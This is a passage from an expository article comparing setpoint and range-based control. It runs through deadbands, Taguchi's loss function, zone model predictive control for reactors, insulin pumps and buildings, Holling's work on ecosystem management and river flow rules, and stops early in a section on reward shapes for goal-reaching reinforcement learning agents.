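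Shop-floor managers often don't know their costs this exactly. Box and Luceño (1997) cover deadbands in *Statistical control by monitoring and feedback adjustment*, where they call the method "bounded adjustment". As Del Castillo and Göb note, Box and Luceño stressed that a user can choose a band without estimating any costs, by comparing how often each band would require an adjustment with how far the process would stray from its target.

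A deadband differs from a tolerance range, although the controller leaves some deviations alone in both cases. Every rod inside the machinist's band still loses value if it isn't exactly 10 mm long. If adjustments become cheaper, the band should shrink, whereas a tolerance range would stay the same. The band applies to the forecast rather than the latest result, so it avoids the mistake shown in the funnel experiment. For a process with only common causes, the forecast stays on target and the policy never requires an adjustment.

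According to Del Castillo and Göb, Jensen and Vardeman found in 1993 that a band is also optimal when adjusting costs nothing but the operator can't set the machine precisely. A small correction may then introduce a larger error than it removes.

### Taguchi's case for the target

Genichi Taguchi, a Japanese engineer and statistician, defined quality as "the loss imparted to society from the time the product is shipped" (quoted in Lofthouse, 1999, *The Taguchi loss function*). A part can pass inspection and still wear out early or fit badly, and the owner bears that loss. Taguchi modelled it as the squared loss (x − t)² multiplied by a price k. *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering* traces the formula to the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss.

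He criticised the habit of treating every part inside the limits as equally good. By the machinist's figures, a rod 0.099 mm too long causes a loss of 98 cents and one 0.101 mm too long causes a loss of $1.02. An inspector passes the first and scraps the second, although the two are almost identical. A rod only 0.01 mm too long causes a loss of one cent, but the inspector records it as a pass, the same as the first rod.

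The standard illustration compares Sony television sets made in Japan and in San Diego. Both factories worked to the same limits for colour density. In the usual version, nearly all the San Diego sets fell within the limits but were spread evenly across them, while the Japanese sets clustered around the target, with a few outside the limits. American buyers are said to have preferred the Japanese sets.

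The evidence for this story is thin. Textbooks generally trace it to a 1979 report in the Japanese newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, and most people know it from retellings such as Riemer's, which uses it to show how managers can apply Taguchi's formula. The retellings tend to show two smooth curves without sample sizes or measurements, and the two factories may have differed in other ways that buyers noticed. The story therefore illustrates the arithmetic better than it shows what customers minded.

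The arithmetic is sound. Let the limits be t ± D. If output is spread evenly between them, averaging (x − t)² across the range gives a variance of D²/3. If output instead follows a bell curve centred on the target with standard deviation D/3, its variance is D²/9. Both factories are on target on average, so by the identity in the previous section, each factory's expected loss is k times its variance. The evenly spread output therefore has three times the expected loss, although all of its units pass and 27 in 10,000 fail at the other factory. A manager who rewarded the factories on pass rates would favour the one with the higher expected loss.

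### Where the loss really begins

Taguchi's conclusion depends on the shape of the loss. A smooth loss with its minimum at the target looks like a parabola nearby only if it curves upwards there, a condition that a common defence of the squared formula omits. If customers can't notice small deviations, the right value of k near the target is zero, and a positive k would count losses that nobody bears.

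The rods show how much this matters. Each figure below is the average loss per rod, with limits of ±0.1 mm and the same $100 per squared millimetre beyond any flat stretch:

| True loss | Output spread evenly between the limits | Bell curve centred on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from the target outwards | 33 cents | 11 cents |
| Zero up to 0.05 mm, then rises | 4.2 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Zero up to 0.1 mm, then rises | 0 | less than 0.01 cents |

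The centred factory still does better in the second row, because the inspector's limits are wider than the range of variation that customers don't notice. Taguchi's argument therefore fails only if the loss is flat in the middle and the tolerance limits sit where the loss begins. Both are true in the third row, so the extra precision gains nothing there.

The table doesn't show whether anyone can achieve the tighter spread. If the evenly spread output comes from a machine that drifts back and forth, an operator can narrow the spread by adjusting the machine. If it comes from common causes, adjusting after each rod will widen the spread, even though Taguchi is right to count the loss. Someone then has to change the process itself, for example by buying more consistent steel. Taguchi took this approach. He used orthogonal arrays, which are planned experiments that vary several design settings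 at once in a balanced pattern, to find settings at which the product varies less. According to *Strengths and Limitations*, nearly half of his arrays were classical designs that the statistician Ronald Fisher had developed earlier.

Factories can combine the two approaches. In *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control*, Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues (1992) use automatic adjustment to reduce predictable variation, then monitor the whole system, including the adjustments, to find and remove unexpected causes of variation.

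Whether a redesign is worthwhile again depends on the true loss. Suppose better steel would turn the evenly spread output into the bell curve and add 10 cents to the cost of each rod. If the loss grows with any distance from the target, the change saves 22 cents per rod and is well worth making. If customers don't notice errors below 0.05 mm, it saves less than 4 cents and isn't worth making, because most of the variation it removes is harmless.

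## How do engineers control a process to a range instead of a setpoint?

The machinist adjusts one machine and sees the result on the next rod. In an oil refinery, one valve may affect several temperatures and pressures for hours, so a sensible correction depends on what the process will do next. Engineers often handle this with model predictive control (MPC), which originated in the late 1970s for refineries and power plants, according to *Convergence and Stability Analysis of the Extended Infinite Horizon Model Predictive Control* (Alvarez, de Bernardini and Gallesco, 2024). An MPC controller can aim for either a setpoint or a range.

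### Predict, optimise, apply, repeat

At every time step, an MPC controller measures the current state, uses a model of the process to predict what different sequences of actions would do, and finds the sequence that minimises its objective function. It applies only the first action before measuring and optimising again. By contrast, the learned controllers that researchers have trained for balloons and fusion plasmas do their optimising in advance.

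For a setpoint t, the usual cost in one variable is

V = Σ q(yⱼ − t)² + Σ R(Δuⱼ)²

where yⱼ is the predicted output j steps ahead, Δuⱼ is the planned change in the input at that step, and q and R are weights. Alvarez and colleagues also include a slack variable, an amount by which the plan may miss the setpoint at a further cost. Without it, a large disturbance could leave the controller with no plan that satisfies all its constraints.

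Suppose that turning a room's heating down by one notch makes the room 1 °C cooler an hour later, and that it then stays at the new temperature. The room is at 24 °C, the setpoint is 20 °C, both weights are 1, and the controller plans two hourly moves, a and b. It minimises

(4 + a)² + (4 + a + b)² + a² + b²

The best plan is a = −2.4 and b = −0.8, which would bring the room to 21.6 °C and then 20.8 °C. The controller turns the heating down by 2.4 notches. During the hour someone opens a window, so the room reaches 20.6 °C instead of 21.6 °C. The controller discards the planned move of −0.8, solves the problem again from 20.6 °C and turns the heating down by another 0.36 notches.

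### Letting the setpoint move

In 2009 González and Odloak published a version of MPC for zone control. It keeps a setpoint, but the optimiser may place it anywhere in the range. Alvarez and colleagues give the cost function, which for one output and one input is

V = Σ q(yⱼ − s − δ)² + Σ p(uⱼ − u* − γ)² + Σ R(Δuⱼ)² + Sδ² + Tγ²

with a ≤ s ≤ b. Here s is the movable setpoint, a and b are the edges of the range, u* is an optional target for the input, and δ and γ are slack variables with their own weights, S and T.

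Leave out the input target and the slack, and give the room a range of 18 to 22 °C. For any fixed s, the best two-move plan costs 0.6(24 − s)², so the optimiser places s at 22 °C, the nearest edge. The rest of the calculation is the same as before:

| | Setpoint of 20 °C | Range of 18 to 22 °C |
|---|---|---|
| First move | −2.4 | −1.2 |
| Predicted temperatures | 21.6, then 20.8 °C | 22.8, then 22.4 °C |
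| Measured after the window opens | 20.6 °C | 21.8 °C |
| Next move | −0.36 | 0 |

Once the room is at 21.8 °C, the optimiser can also set s to 21.8 °C, so the predicted deviation is zero and the controller makes no move.

### Measuring distance from the range

Zone tracking does without a setpoint. Huang, Liu and Huang (2023), in *Robust MPC with Zone Tracking*, charge each predicted value for its distance from the range:

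ℓ(y) = min over z in [a, b] of c₁|y − z| + c₂(y − z)²

The slack variable z can take any value in the range, so the minimisation sets it to the value nearest to y. If c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 1, this is the squared range loss from the heating example.

In the worked step above, zone tracking gives the same moves as the movable setpoint. The two methods differ when the output is predicted to vary inside the range. Suppose the model predicts 19 °C for the next hour and 21 °C for the one after, because the sun is coming out. Zone tracking gives both hours a penalty of zero. With a movable setpoint, the optimiser must choose one value of s for the whole plan. Its best choice is 20 °C, which still gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, so the controller will act to flatten the temperature. A movable setpoint therefore allows rooms to differ from one another but discourages each room from changing over time.

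The linear term c₁|y − z| matters when the objective also contains another term, such as an energy penalty. With only a squared penalty on leaving the range, the rooms with an energy penalty of 0.1 per degree ended slightly below their lower limit of 16 °C. If c₁ is larger than 0.1, they stop at exactly 16 °C. Huang and colleagues use a large c₁ so that staying in the range takes priority over any economic aim.

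### What the freedom is for

A controller that only has to keep a process within a range can sometimes do nothing. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) describes a controller that sets its control signal to zero below an "activation threshold". This resembles a deadband, although the threshold isn't based on the cost of adjusting. The paper uses zero mainly because it simplifies a proof, and suggests that holding the previous signal may often be better. In a heated room in winter, a signal of zero lets the room cool, while holding the previous signal keeps the temperature roughly steady.

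Ranges also let a controller meet more requirements at once. Two valves can't generally hold three temperatures at three exact values, but they may be able to keep all three in range. If some freedom is left over, the controller can move its inputs towards cheaper settings, which in a refinery often come from a separate economic calculation. The in-house control package at Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, includes MPC of this kind and runs in many units of the country's main refineries.

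An input target can remove all the freedom that a range allows. Alvarez and colleagues prove that, for a stable process and a suitable choice of weights, the controller's objective function falls to zero if the target input produces an output inside the range. The input then settles at its target, which determines where the output settles. If 1,000 identical rooms have the same input target and the same weather, they all end at the same temperature, even though the range allows many others.

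Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Economic zone data-enabled predictive control for connected open water systems*, tested range control in a simulation of 14 connected waterways with 13 weirs, 11 pumps and 4 sluice gates. The controller predicted water levels directly from recorded data instead of a fitted model. It first found how close to the desired ranges it could keep the levels, then minimised pumping energy without making that result worse. It kept the levels in range 97% of the time and used 44% less energy than a version that tracked exact levels and also tried to save energy. Both versions used the same prediction method, so the comparison is a fairly direct test of the objective, although only in simulation.

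### Why the process goes to the edge

A secondary aim usually improves as the process moves in one direction, so the best point in the range is often on its boundary. *Robust economic model predictive control with zone tracking* (Decardi-Nelson and Liu, 2021) shows this with a simulated chemical reactor that turns substance A into substance B and gives off heat. The controller adjusts the coolant to keep the reactor between 348 and 352 K (about 75 to 79 °C), and its secondary aim is to leave as little A as possible. Hotter mixtures react faster, so the best steady temperature in the range is 352.0 K, the upper limit.

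In the simulation, a controller aiming at 352 K kept crossing the limit because the temperature and concentration of the liquid entering the reactor varied at random. Decardi-Nelson and Liu instead had the controller track a smaller zone inside the range, with a best steady temperature of 350.97 K. At that temperature, the steady concentration of A is slightly higher, 0.483 mol per litre instead of 0.465. But over 1,000 steps the average total cost, including penalties for leaving the range, was 0.482 with the inner zone and 0.530 without it. Raising the risk factor, which controls the size of the inner zone, improved the average result up to a value of 35. Above that, violations of the range made it worse.

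Huang and colleagues use a simpler rule on the same reactor. They estimate the largest temperature shift that a disturbance can cause in one step, 0.511 K, and move both edges of the allowed range inwards by that amount. The temperature sometimes left the inner zone of about 348.5 to 351.5 K but stayed within the real limits.

They also ran the controller with no secondary aim, and without disturbances it settled at the centre of the range. The objective does not favour the centre, so this presumably comes from how the numerical solver picks among equally good plans. If an engineer copied this controller to 100 reactors, all 100 might settle at 350 K.

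The rooms with the energy penalty show how to calculate a margin. Suppose disturbances now leave each room anywhere from 1 °C below to 1 °C above the temperature the controller aims for, with equal probability. Let the controller aim m degrees above the lower edge, where m is between 0 and 1. With the energy penalty of 0.1 per degree and the squared range penalty, the expected cost is

0.1m + (1 − m)³/6

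The expected cost is smallest at m = 0.55, where it equals 0.07. A controller that ignores the disturbances aims for 15.95 °C and has an expected cost of 0.19. A setpoint at the centre of the range, 20 °C, has a cost of 0.4 because of the extra heating.

The setpoint beats the controller that ignores disturbances when the range is narrower, between 2 and about 3.8 °C wide, because the centre is close enough to the edge that the extra heating costs less than the violations. A range with a well-chosen margin beats both, but the engineer has to know how large the disturbances are.

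Decardi-Nelson and Liu found the same ordering in a harder case. In *Robust economic MPC of the absorption column in post-combustion carbon capture* (2022), they simulated a column that removes carbon dioxide from a power plant's exhaust. The controller was to capture 85 to 90% of the gas, and as much as possible within that range. Lower scores are better:

| Zone the controller tracked | Average cost |
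|---|---|
| The full range | −0.728 |
| An inner zone at the centre of the range | −0.868 |
| An inner zone from their algorithm | −0.886 |

Just staying near the centre achieved almost 90% of the improvement. But the penalties in this example are steep. Going one percentage point outside the range incurs a penalty of 1, which is more than the full credit of 0.9 for capturing 90% of the gas. A milder penalty would narrow the gap and might make the full range the best choice.

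When the exhaust gas flow varied, the full range did slightly better than the algorithm's inner zone as the power plant ramped up (−0.895 against −0.881, where lower is better) but much worse as it ramped down (−0.453 against −0.892). The inner zone's results were nearly the same in both phases.

### Staying in the range

A controller can't always keep a process inside its range, even if the process is there now. A room at 21.9 °C with a hot concrete floor may rise above its 22 °C limit even if the heating is switched off at once, whereas the same air temperature is safe if the floor is cool. Control engineers therefore look for a control invariant set, which is a set of states where the controller always has an action that keeps the process in the set at the next step. For the room, each state is a combination of air and floor temperature, and the set excludes a hot floor combined with air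 near the upper limit.

MPC designs often require every plan to end inside such a set. Otherwise a controller that looks only a few steps ahead may choose a plan that scores well over those steps but leaves no good options afterwards. When Huang and colleagues removed this requirement from a controller that looked three steps ahead, the controller still reached the best operating point, but it broke the reactor's hard limits on the way and took many more steps to settle.

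If this requirement is met and the model matches the process, a short argument shows that the controller is stable. At each new step, the controller could keep the rest of its previous plan and add one more action that holds the process in the invariant set. The total penalty for this plan is at most the previous plan's total minus the penalty for the step that has just passed. The new best plan must be at least as good, so the total keeps falling until there is no deviation left to penalise.

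The cost in zone tracking is zero everywhere in the invariant set, rather than only at a single setpoint. The argument therefore proves that the process enters the set and stays there, but not where in the set it settles. Disturbances weaken the guarantees for both setpoints and ranges. The smaller inner zones restore the guarantee for ranges by leaving a margin for the deviations that disturbances cause.

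### Insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes can't make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller that sets the dose. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low glucose, and the pump can't remove insulin once it has been delivered. The sensor's readings are also late and noisy, so a controller that aims for an exact value will respond to some changes that are only sensor error.

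In *Zone Model Predictive Control*, Grosman, Dassau and colleagues (2010) proposed controlling blood glucose to a range instead of a setpoint, and tested this on a patient simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts. These controllers typically aim to keep blood glucose between 80 and 140 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Later designs can change the range with the time of day to reduce the risk of low glucose during sleep.

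Forlenza, Deshpande and colleagues (2017) tested a zone controller at home in *Application of Zone Model Predictive Control Artificial Pancreas During Extended Use*. Nineteen adults spent two weeks using the controller and two weeks using a sensor and pump without automatic control, in random order. They wore their sensors and infusion sets for longer than usual to provoke failures. Their glucose was between 70 and 140 mg/dL for 48.1% of the time with the controller and 39.2% without it, a difference of about two hours a day.

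The trial shows that automatic control helped, but not that the range was the reason. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pools six trials of a commercial automated system, with 547 patients, and reports a similar gain of 10 percentage points over standard treatment. Setpoint controllers also do well. *Performance of Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm with Moderate Intensity Exercise* reports that a controller with adjustable setpoints kept patients between 70 and 140 mg/dL for 60.3% of the time over 54 hours. That is higher than in the trial by Forlenza and colleagues, but the patients, test length and conditions all differed. A fair comparison would test a range and a setpoint on the same patients, with the same model and safety rules.

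There is better evidence that the position of the range matters. Doctors recommend lower glucose during pregnancy, with a target of 63 to 140 mg/dL. *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* compares three controllers on simulated patients: a baseline, the same controller with only its zone lowered, and a version retuned throughout. In one scenario, time in the target range rose from 85.3% with the baseline to 90.7% with the new zone and 91.3% with full retuning, so the zone accounted for most of the gain. In a harder scenario, the figures were 61.8%, 69.8% and 76.4%, so the zone accounted for about half. The lower zone also increased the risk of low glucose. In the first scenario, time below 63 mg/dL rose from 0.06% (about one minute a day) to 0.26% (four minutes) with the new zone and 0.58% (eight minutes) with full retuning.

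### Buildings

The findings of Arens and colleagues support wider temperature ranges in offices. The simplest way to use a wider range is a "zero energy band". *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes this as a range in which the temperature floats and the building uses no heating or cooling.

MPC can also use the range to shift energy use over time, for example by warming rooms towards the top of the range before electricity becomes expensive. *Distributed Model Predictive Control for Energy and Comfort Optimization in Large Buildings* (2026) simulated a nine-floor building with 36 zones. When electricity was expensive, the controller gave up some comfort but kept the temperature in the comfortable range while people were there. The zones followed a consistent daily pattern, as expected, since they all responded to the same prices and every floor had the same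 layout. Shared prices can therefore bring rooms to similar temperatures even when the range allows them to differ.

Designers still have to decide how strictly the controller should enforce the limits of the range. They usually penalise the squared violation, but Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, point out that the same penalty weight leads to different violations in different buildings and weather. They instead let the user set a budget in kelvin-hours, where one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the range for one hour. The controller tracks how much of the budget the room has used. If the room is under budget, the controller widens the range, for instance from 21–25 °C to at most 20–26 °C, and if the room is over budget, it tightens the range again.

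In a simulated single-zone building with a very small violation budget, this controller used 31.9% less energy than the simulator's default controller and reduced violations by 36.2%. With two connected zones, it saved about 19 to 20% of the energy. Shi and Jones then ran three six-day tests in an occupied home with a heat pump, where average violations stayed close to or below the budget. They also cite a related controller that used 20.5% less energy than the default in a campus building while keeping violations to 5% of the time.

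The controllers in these comparisons differ in their prediction method as well as their objective, so only part of the saving may come from the range. *Emerging Paradigms in the Energy Sector* (2025) reports smaller savings from a trial in an office building that was already well run. Optimised control typically cut energy costs by 3 to 8% at a similar level of comfort, with the largest savings where electricity prices varied during the day. The trial counted an hour as comfortable if the temperature was within 1 °C of the setpoint.

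The saving is also hard to measure in field trials. *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates* (2026) warns about trials that control only part of a building. If the test rooms cool to the bottom of their range, heat flows into them from the rooms next door, whose heaters then use more energy. Metering only the test rooms therefore overstates the saving.

### What a setpoint does better

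A setpoint makes the result easier to predict than a range does. If a reactor has a setpoint of 350 K, a reading of 351.5 K gives the operator a reason to look for a fault. With a range of 348 to 352 K, the same reading could result from a fault, a change in prices or the solver's choice among equally good plans. Predictability matters most when other equipment or people depend on a steady value.

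A setpoint also takes less design work. A range controller needs sensible edges, and if it has a secondary aim, it also needs an invariant set and a margin that suits the disturbances. The invariant set can be hard to compute. Decardi-Nelson and Liu used one method for the reactor, whose model has two variables, but that method was impractical for the carbon-capture column, whose model has 50. For the column, they had to use a simpler approximation and add a margin by hand.

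A setpoint at the centre of a range keeps the process away from hard limits without any of this. That distance may be worth more than the energy saved or yield gained by using a range if crossing a limit could injure someone or destroy equipment and the size of possible disturbances is unknown.

A controller with a setpoint can have some of the flexibility of a range. Krupa and colleagues describe controllers that steer towards a temporary setpoint chosen by the optimiser, while a penalty draws this setpoint towards the real one. Such a controller can cope with a sudden change of setpoint, and if it can't reach the real setpoint, it settles at the closest value it can. The temporary setpoint makes the optimisation more complex. It can also make the path to the real setpoint slightly worse, though a suitable penalty avoids this. When the controller can reach the real setpoint, it still removes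 harmless variation, because its target is still unnecessarily exact.

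## What happens when managers of ecosystems hold a variable to a fixed level?

The process controllers in the previous section had a model of the process, and the limits of the range stayed where engineers had set them. People who manage forests, fisheries and rangelands often have no reliable model, and their management can change how much disturbance an ecosystem will withstand. From the 1970s onwards, the ecologist C. S. Holling collected cases in which managers seemed to succeed in holding one variable steady, but removed some useful variation in the process, and the ecosystem eventually became much more fragile.

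### The argument

The central claim of *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* (Holling and Meffe, 1996) is that when managers reduce the natural range of variation in an ecosystem, it becomes less resilient. Holling and Meffe accept that control often works, for example in hygiene, medicine and food storage. They argue that it works when a problem is well defined, fairly simple and roughly linear, and that ecosystems seldom meet these conditions.

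In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), Holling distinguishes engineering resilience, which is how quickly a system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance, from ecological resilience, which is how large a disturbance it can absorb before it changes into something else, as when grassland turns into shrubland. A system can have much of the first and little of the second, like a ball in a small, steep bowl that returns quickly to the bottom but goes over the rim after a moderate push. Managers can therefore make an ecosystem steadier from year to year while bringing it closer to collapse.

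Holling's clearest case is the dry grassland of eastern and southern Africa. Wild herds used to graze it intensely and then move on. Some of its grasses have deep roots and survive both grazing and drought. Others grow faster and feed animals better, but suffer in a drought. The deep-rooted grasses had the advantage while the herds were grazing, and the fast-growing ones had it between visits, so both persisted. Ranchers replaced this intermittent grazing with a constant, moderate number of cattle. Without intense grazing, the fast-growing grasses crowded out the deep-rooted ones, and the land produced more for a while. A drought could then turn it into shrubland, perhaps permanently.

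A tolerance range on the number of cattle would not have prevented this, because a constant moderate herd would satisfy even a range from no cattle to a very large herd. The grassland needs the pulses, so the objective has to include the right amount of variation, as the retrained weather model's objective did.

### Pests, fires, floods and fish

In the 1950s and 1960s, managers sprayed forests in eastern Canada to suppress the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that eats the needles of fir and spruce. The spraying kept trees alive and protected the pulp and paper industry, which built more mills. It also left larger and more uniform areas of moderate infestation and partly protected foliage, which could feed a worse outbreak than any before. In the late 1970s, an inventory in New Brunswick showed that the province didn't have enough wood for its existing mills.

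Fire suppression has a similar result, as Holling (1981) noted in *Forest insects, forest fires, and resilience*. Small fires burn dead wood and thin out young trees. If crews put out every small fire, fuel builds up, and the fire they eventually fail to contain is larger and more expensive.

Levees stop small floods, so people build on land that used to flood often. Much of the added risk comes from this development, because a river that overtops the levee does more damage than it would have done to open fields. Levees also cut the floodplain off from the water and silt that its plants and fish depend on.

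On the west coast of North America, salmon hatcheries made catches larger and more predictable. Fishermen invested in more boats and gear, and the extra fishing wiped out many of the less productive wild stocks. The industry then depended on a few hatchery stocks, whose productivity began to fall as ocean conditions changed. A target for a total leaves its parts free to vary, so the total catch could look healthy while individual stocks went extinct.

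Holling reviewed 23 managed ecosystems in a 1995 book chapter, which Solving for Pattern's *Buzz Holling on target-based management* (2012) quotes. In each, managers succeeded in reducing the variability of one target variable, which left the landscape more uniform and more likely to flip into a degraded state. He also found that the agencies focused on doing the same job more cheaply while industries came to rely on the steady supply, changes that made it harder to stop controlling the variable.

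### Three simulated ecosystems

A simulation can isolate the effect of holding a variable steady. A case history can't, because in a real forest the number of insects, the number of mills and the age of the trees all change together. In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) modelled a lake, a fishery and a rangeland, each of which can switch from a desirable state to a bad one. They use the term "safe operating space" for the conditions in which the desirable state lasts. This space resembles a tolerance range, since the ecosystem may vary freely inside it. They tested whether reducing variation inside the space moves its edges.

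The first model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where phosphorus feeds algae. Without random shocks, the water stays clear at annual phosphorus inputs below 1.47 grams per square metre and becomes permanently murky above 1.84 grams. At inputs in this range, phosphorus cycles between the water and the sediment. The simulated manager runs a sewage plant and slightly raises or lowers its discharge to offset recent shocks. This made the water quality steadier over periods shorter than about six years, but less steady over longer ones. The lake also spent less time clear and turned murky at lower phosphorus inputs.

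For the fishery, the researchers simulated one manager who smoothed the environmental shocks and another who smoothed the catch. In both cases, the fish population collapsed at a lower harvest rate than it did without smoothing. Smoothing the catch also raised the average harvest slightly, so taking more fish may have caused part of the harm in that case.

In the rangeland simulation, managers steadied the grass from year to year by cutting, burning or poisoning woody plants. The grass then collapsed at a lower density of cattle. When managers instead controlled the woody plants to reduce slow swings in the grass, and accepted larger swings from one year to the next, the grass stayed plentiful at every cattle density simulated. Managers actively control the woody plants under both policies, so the results are evidence against suppressing short-term variation in particular.

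### Steadier years and worse decades

In a linear system, feedback that reduces variance at some timescales increases it at others, which control engineers call the waterbed effect. The sum of the logarithms of the variances stays the same. Suppose fast and slow fluctuations cover equal shares of the frequency range, with variances of 1 and 4. Halving the fast variance doubles the slow one, which raises the sum of the variances from 5 to 8.5. Halving the slow variance instead doubles the fast one, which lowers the sum to 4. Carpenter and colleagues point out that no equally complete law exists for nonlinear systems like their three ecosystems, although the simulations behaved similarly.

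Slow fluctuations are more dangerous because bad years cluster. Suppose two lakes have yearly phosphorus shocks with the same variance, but the shocks are independent in the first lake and correlated over time in the second, with a correlation of 0.6 between consecutive years, 0.36 between years two apart, and so on. The second lake looks steadier because its typical change from one year to the next is 37% smaller. But the standard deviation of its ten-year total is 1.8 times as large, and a lake whose sediment stores phosphorus responds to the total.

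Deming's second rule for the funnel has the opposite effect. Individual errors are larger, but they mostly cancel out over a long run. Whether this is better than slow drift depends on whether the loss comes from each error separately or from their sum.

Smoothing also removes a warning sign, because an ecosystem's variance usually rises steeply as it approaches a threshold. Carpenter, the lead researcher, said in a UW–Madison news release, "When we make complex systems too predictable, we set the stage for collapse." The simulations support a narrower conclusion, because all three models contain a threshold by design and the harm came from shifting variation to longer timescales.

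Later work only partly fills this gap. *Should I stay or should I go?* reports a similar trade-off between reducing variance and staying safe for people who live by foraging, but it too relies on a model. *Harvested populations are more variable only in more variable environments* describes a laboratory experiment on invertebrates. Harvesting made the populations less stable, but it significantly increased their variance only when the environment also varied. The experiment tested harvesting, not smoothing, but it shows that the type of environmental variation matters in living populations.

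### Rivers that may depart from nature by a set amount

River managers have turned the case for natural variation into working rules. The older practice was to set a minimum flow, which is a range with one edge. Suppose towns and farms take as much water as the rule permits, and a large dam can store whatever they don't use at once. The flows below are in cubic metres per second:

| Natural flow | Left in the river with a minimum of 8 | Left in the river if users may take 10% |
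|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 40 | 8 | 36 |
| 200 | 8 | 180 |

The minimum becomes the permanent flow because demand for water pushes the river to the edge of its allowed range, just as an energy penalty pushed the heated rooms to the edge of theirs. The percentage rule sets a separate range for each day, close to that day's natural flow. If users always take the full 10%, the standard deviation of the flow falls by only 10%, and floods and dry spells still come at their usual times.

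Richter, Davis and colleagues (2011), in *A Presumptive Standard for Environmental Flow Protection*, proposed limits on changes to daily flow for rivers that nobody has studied in detail. A change of no more than 10% should give high protection, and a change of 11 to 20% should give moderate protection. Above 20%, they expect moderate to major ecological damage.

An earlier method, from the 1997 paper *How much water does a river need* by Richter and others, sets a target range for each of 32 measures of a river's flow. The measures cover the size, timing, frequency, duration and rate of change of flows. By default, each range extends one standard deviation either side of the measure's natural average.

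If a measure follows a bell curve, it falls outside that range in about 32% of years on an undisturbed river. An operator who forced the measure into the range every year would cut its standard deviation by 28% and eliminate the largest floods. These ranges therefore preserve the natural pattern only if the river can still leave them about as often as it did when undisturbed.

The principle is more widely accepted than any one formula. Poff and colleagues (2009) describe it as widely accepted that river life needs a naturally variable flow, not just a minimum. EPA and USGS's *Protecting Aquatic Life from Effects of Hydrologic Alteration* (2016) recommends keeping several components of the flow within their typical range of variation. Trush, Mierau and Rossi (2016) found that the percentage approach has limitations in coastal watersheds, and designed a modified version for salmon streams on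 California's North Coast. They still preferred a general rule to separate studies of each stream, which are slow and expensive and typically measure only the depth and speed of the water.

### Where tight control works

Holling looked for counterexamples to his argument and found one in warm-blooded animals, which hold their body temperature within a narrow band close to the level that would kill them. He found that cold-blooded animals on land can survive internal temperatures across a range of about 40 °C, compared with 30 °C for those in water, where temperatures vary less, and 20 °C for birds and mammals. He concluded that steadiness does reduce resilience in the regulated part of the system. This comparison is weak evidence for a general law because the three broad groups differ in many other ways.

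Birds and mammals flourish even though they keep their internal temperature steady. Holling attributes this partly to their having five overlapping ways to regulate temperature, from sweating to generating heat, so that the failure of one is seldom fatal. A steady internal temperature also lets them stay active across a wider range of outside temperatures than other animals can. The agencies in his case histories, by contrast, typically relied on one method, such as spraying. Holling and Meffe add that successful agencies tend to cut research and monitoring, which leaves them less able to notice when control is failing.

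Natural variation can also cause serious losses. *Assessing trade-offs to inform ecosystem-based fisheries management of forage fish* simulated herring and found that environmental variation could reduce the stock enough to close the fishery, even without any fishing. Holling and Meffe's "Golden Rule" allows for such cases because it requires managers to retain only the "critical types and ranges" of natural variation, though they still have to work out which types are critical.

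### How far the cases can be trusted

Holling's 23 cases show that steady control can precede collapse, but they can't show how often it does. That would require counting all the managed ecosystems where people held a variable steady, including those where nothing went wrong. The cases also combine steady control with other causes. Hatcheries increased the number of salmon as well as keeping it steady, and budworm spraying encouraged companies to build mills that the forest couldn't supply.

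*The pathology of command and control* (Cox, 2016) found that even the most influential statements of the theory were informal and somewhat inconsistent, which makes it hard to test. Cox broke the theory into causal steps that researchers could check individually. He also describes a counterargument to the claim that managing for one goal sacrifices everything else. A species may need a whole habitat to survive, so an agency that protects the species may protect the habitat too. Much of the US Endangered Species Act relies on this reasoning, and conservationists have long argued over how well it works.

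Cox also argues that less control is not always better. With no control at all, users can exhaust a shared fishery or pasture. New Brunswick kept managing its forests after the inventory revealed the shortage. A new law changed the licensing system and gave local companies more freedom to experiment within a set of regional goals and limits. Holling considered this the clearest case he knew of a move towards sustainable management.

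## Does a goal-reaching agent learn better from distance or from success?

Most of the controllers in earlier sections had a model of what their actions would do. A reinforcement learning agent usually starts without one and has to learn by trial and error. The shape of its objective therefore affects whether it learns to reach a target, as well as what it does when it gets there.

The agent follows a policy, a rule that turns its current state into an action. A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as a second input, so one robot arm can learn to put a box wherever its operator asks. Training consists of many episodes, each with a starting state, a goal and a limited number of steps.

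### Two rewards from one measurement

Let d(s, g) be the distance between the agent's state s and the goal g. A distance reward is

r(s, g) = −d(s, g)

A success reward uses a tolerance e:

r(s, g) = 0 if d(s, g) ≤ e, and −1 otherwise

The distance reward is a point target, and the success reward is a tolerance range whose success region is the set of states within e of the goal. A designer who can check whether a state is in that region can also compute its distance from the goal, so both rewards are available for the same task.

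A distance reward shows the agent at every step whether it is getting closer. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a yes-or-no reward for reaching the goal extremely sparse, because the agent gets no useful feedback until it arrives.

Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, calculated how much this guidance is worth in a model simple enough to solve. The agent picks one number per episode and has to learn to pick a target number. If the reward falls with the squared distance, learning time grows with the logarithm of the starting error. If the reward is close to zero except near the target, learning time grows roughly as

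exp(D²/2) / D²

where D is the starting error divided by the target's effective width. This width combines the tolerance with the random variation in the agent's own choices.

Suppose training ends when the error is a tenth of that width. An agent that starts six widths away instead of three then needs about 20% longer to learn from distance, but about 119,000 times as long to learn from success. Real agents may do better, because the model omits value functions, which are learned estimates of future reward that help an agent learn more from each rare success.

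### A wall in the way

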